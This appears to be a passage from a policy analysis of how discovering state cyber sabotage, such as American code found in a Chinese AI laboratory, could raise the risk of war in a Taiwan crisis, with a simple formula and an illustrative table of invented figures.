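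Buchanan and Cunningham point out that uncertainty about an intrusion's purpose can also make escalation less likely, because moderate officials may find it easier to persuade their colleagues to wait. They also expect a state to hold back more if it is militarily weaker, has several enemies in cyberspace or has little at stake. These conditions would mostly be absent in a Taiwan crisis, since both sides would have a great deal at stake and China's military disadvantage has shrunk. But the United States does have several enemies in cyberspace, so it would have some reason to worry about blaming the wrong one.

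### Whether sabotage would matter beside Taiwan itself

A war over Taiwan could easily begin without any sabotage. Let *w* be the chance that the crisis would lead to war anyway, *d* the chance that the victim discovers sabotage during the crisis, and *r* the chance that the discovery turns a crisis that would have ended peacefully into a war. Sabotage then adds this much to the risk of war:

(1 − *w*) × *d* × *r*

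The table assumes a 30% chance of discovery. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of war without sabotage | Added risk if *r* is 5% | Added risk if *r* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 percentage points | 5.7 percentage points |
| 20% | 1.2 percentage points | 4.8 percentage points |
| 60% | 0.6 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |

Sabotage matters less when other causes have already made war likely. Adding 0.6 percentage points to a 60% risk of war changes it little, but adding 1.4 points to a 5% risk raises it by more than a quarter. So if a government approved sabotage because relations were calm, and a crisis broke out before the victim found the damage, the government would be taking a larger relative risk than it might think.

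The formula leaves out two opposing effects. Discovery might make some leaders more cautious, as it did many players in the games about hacked nuclear command systems, which would reduce the added risk. But *r* is probably higher in the worst crises, because leaders who already expect war are more likely to see sabotage as part of it.

The regional fighting of 2024 explains the timing of the war with Iran better than the years of sabotage do, which is a reason not to give sabotage too much weight. Similarly, if a war over Taiwan began after an AI laboratory was hacked, other events might explain its timing better than the hack.

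The discovery of sabotage could do the most harm just as the two governments were about to settle the crisis. Suppose China had offered to end its blockade in return for an American promise about Taiwan, and then found American sabotage code in its leading AI laboratory. Chinese leaders would have a reason to doubt the promise and might continue the blockade, even though the discovery would not change the military balance around the island.
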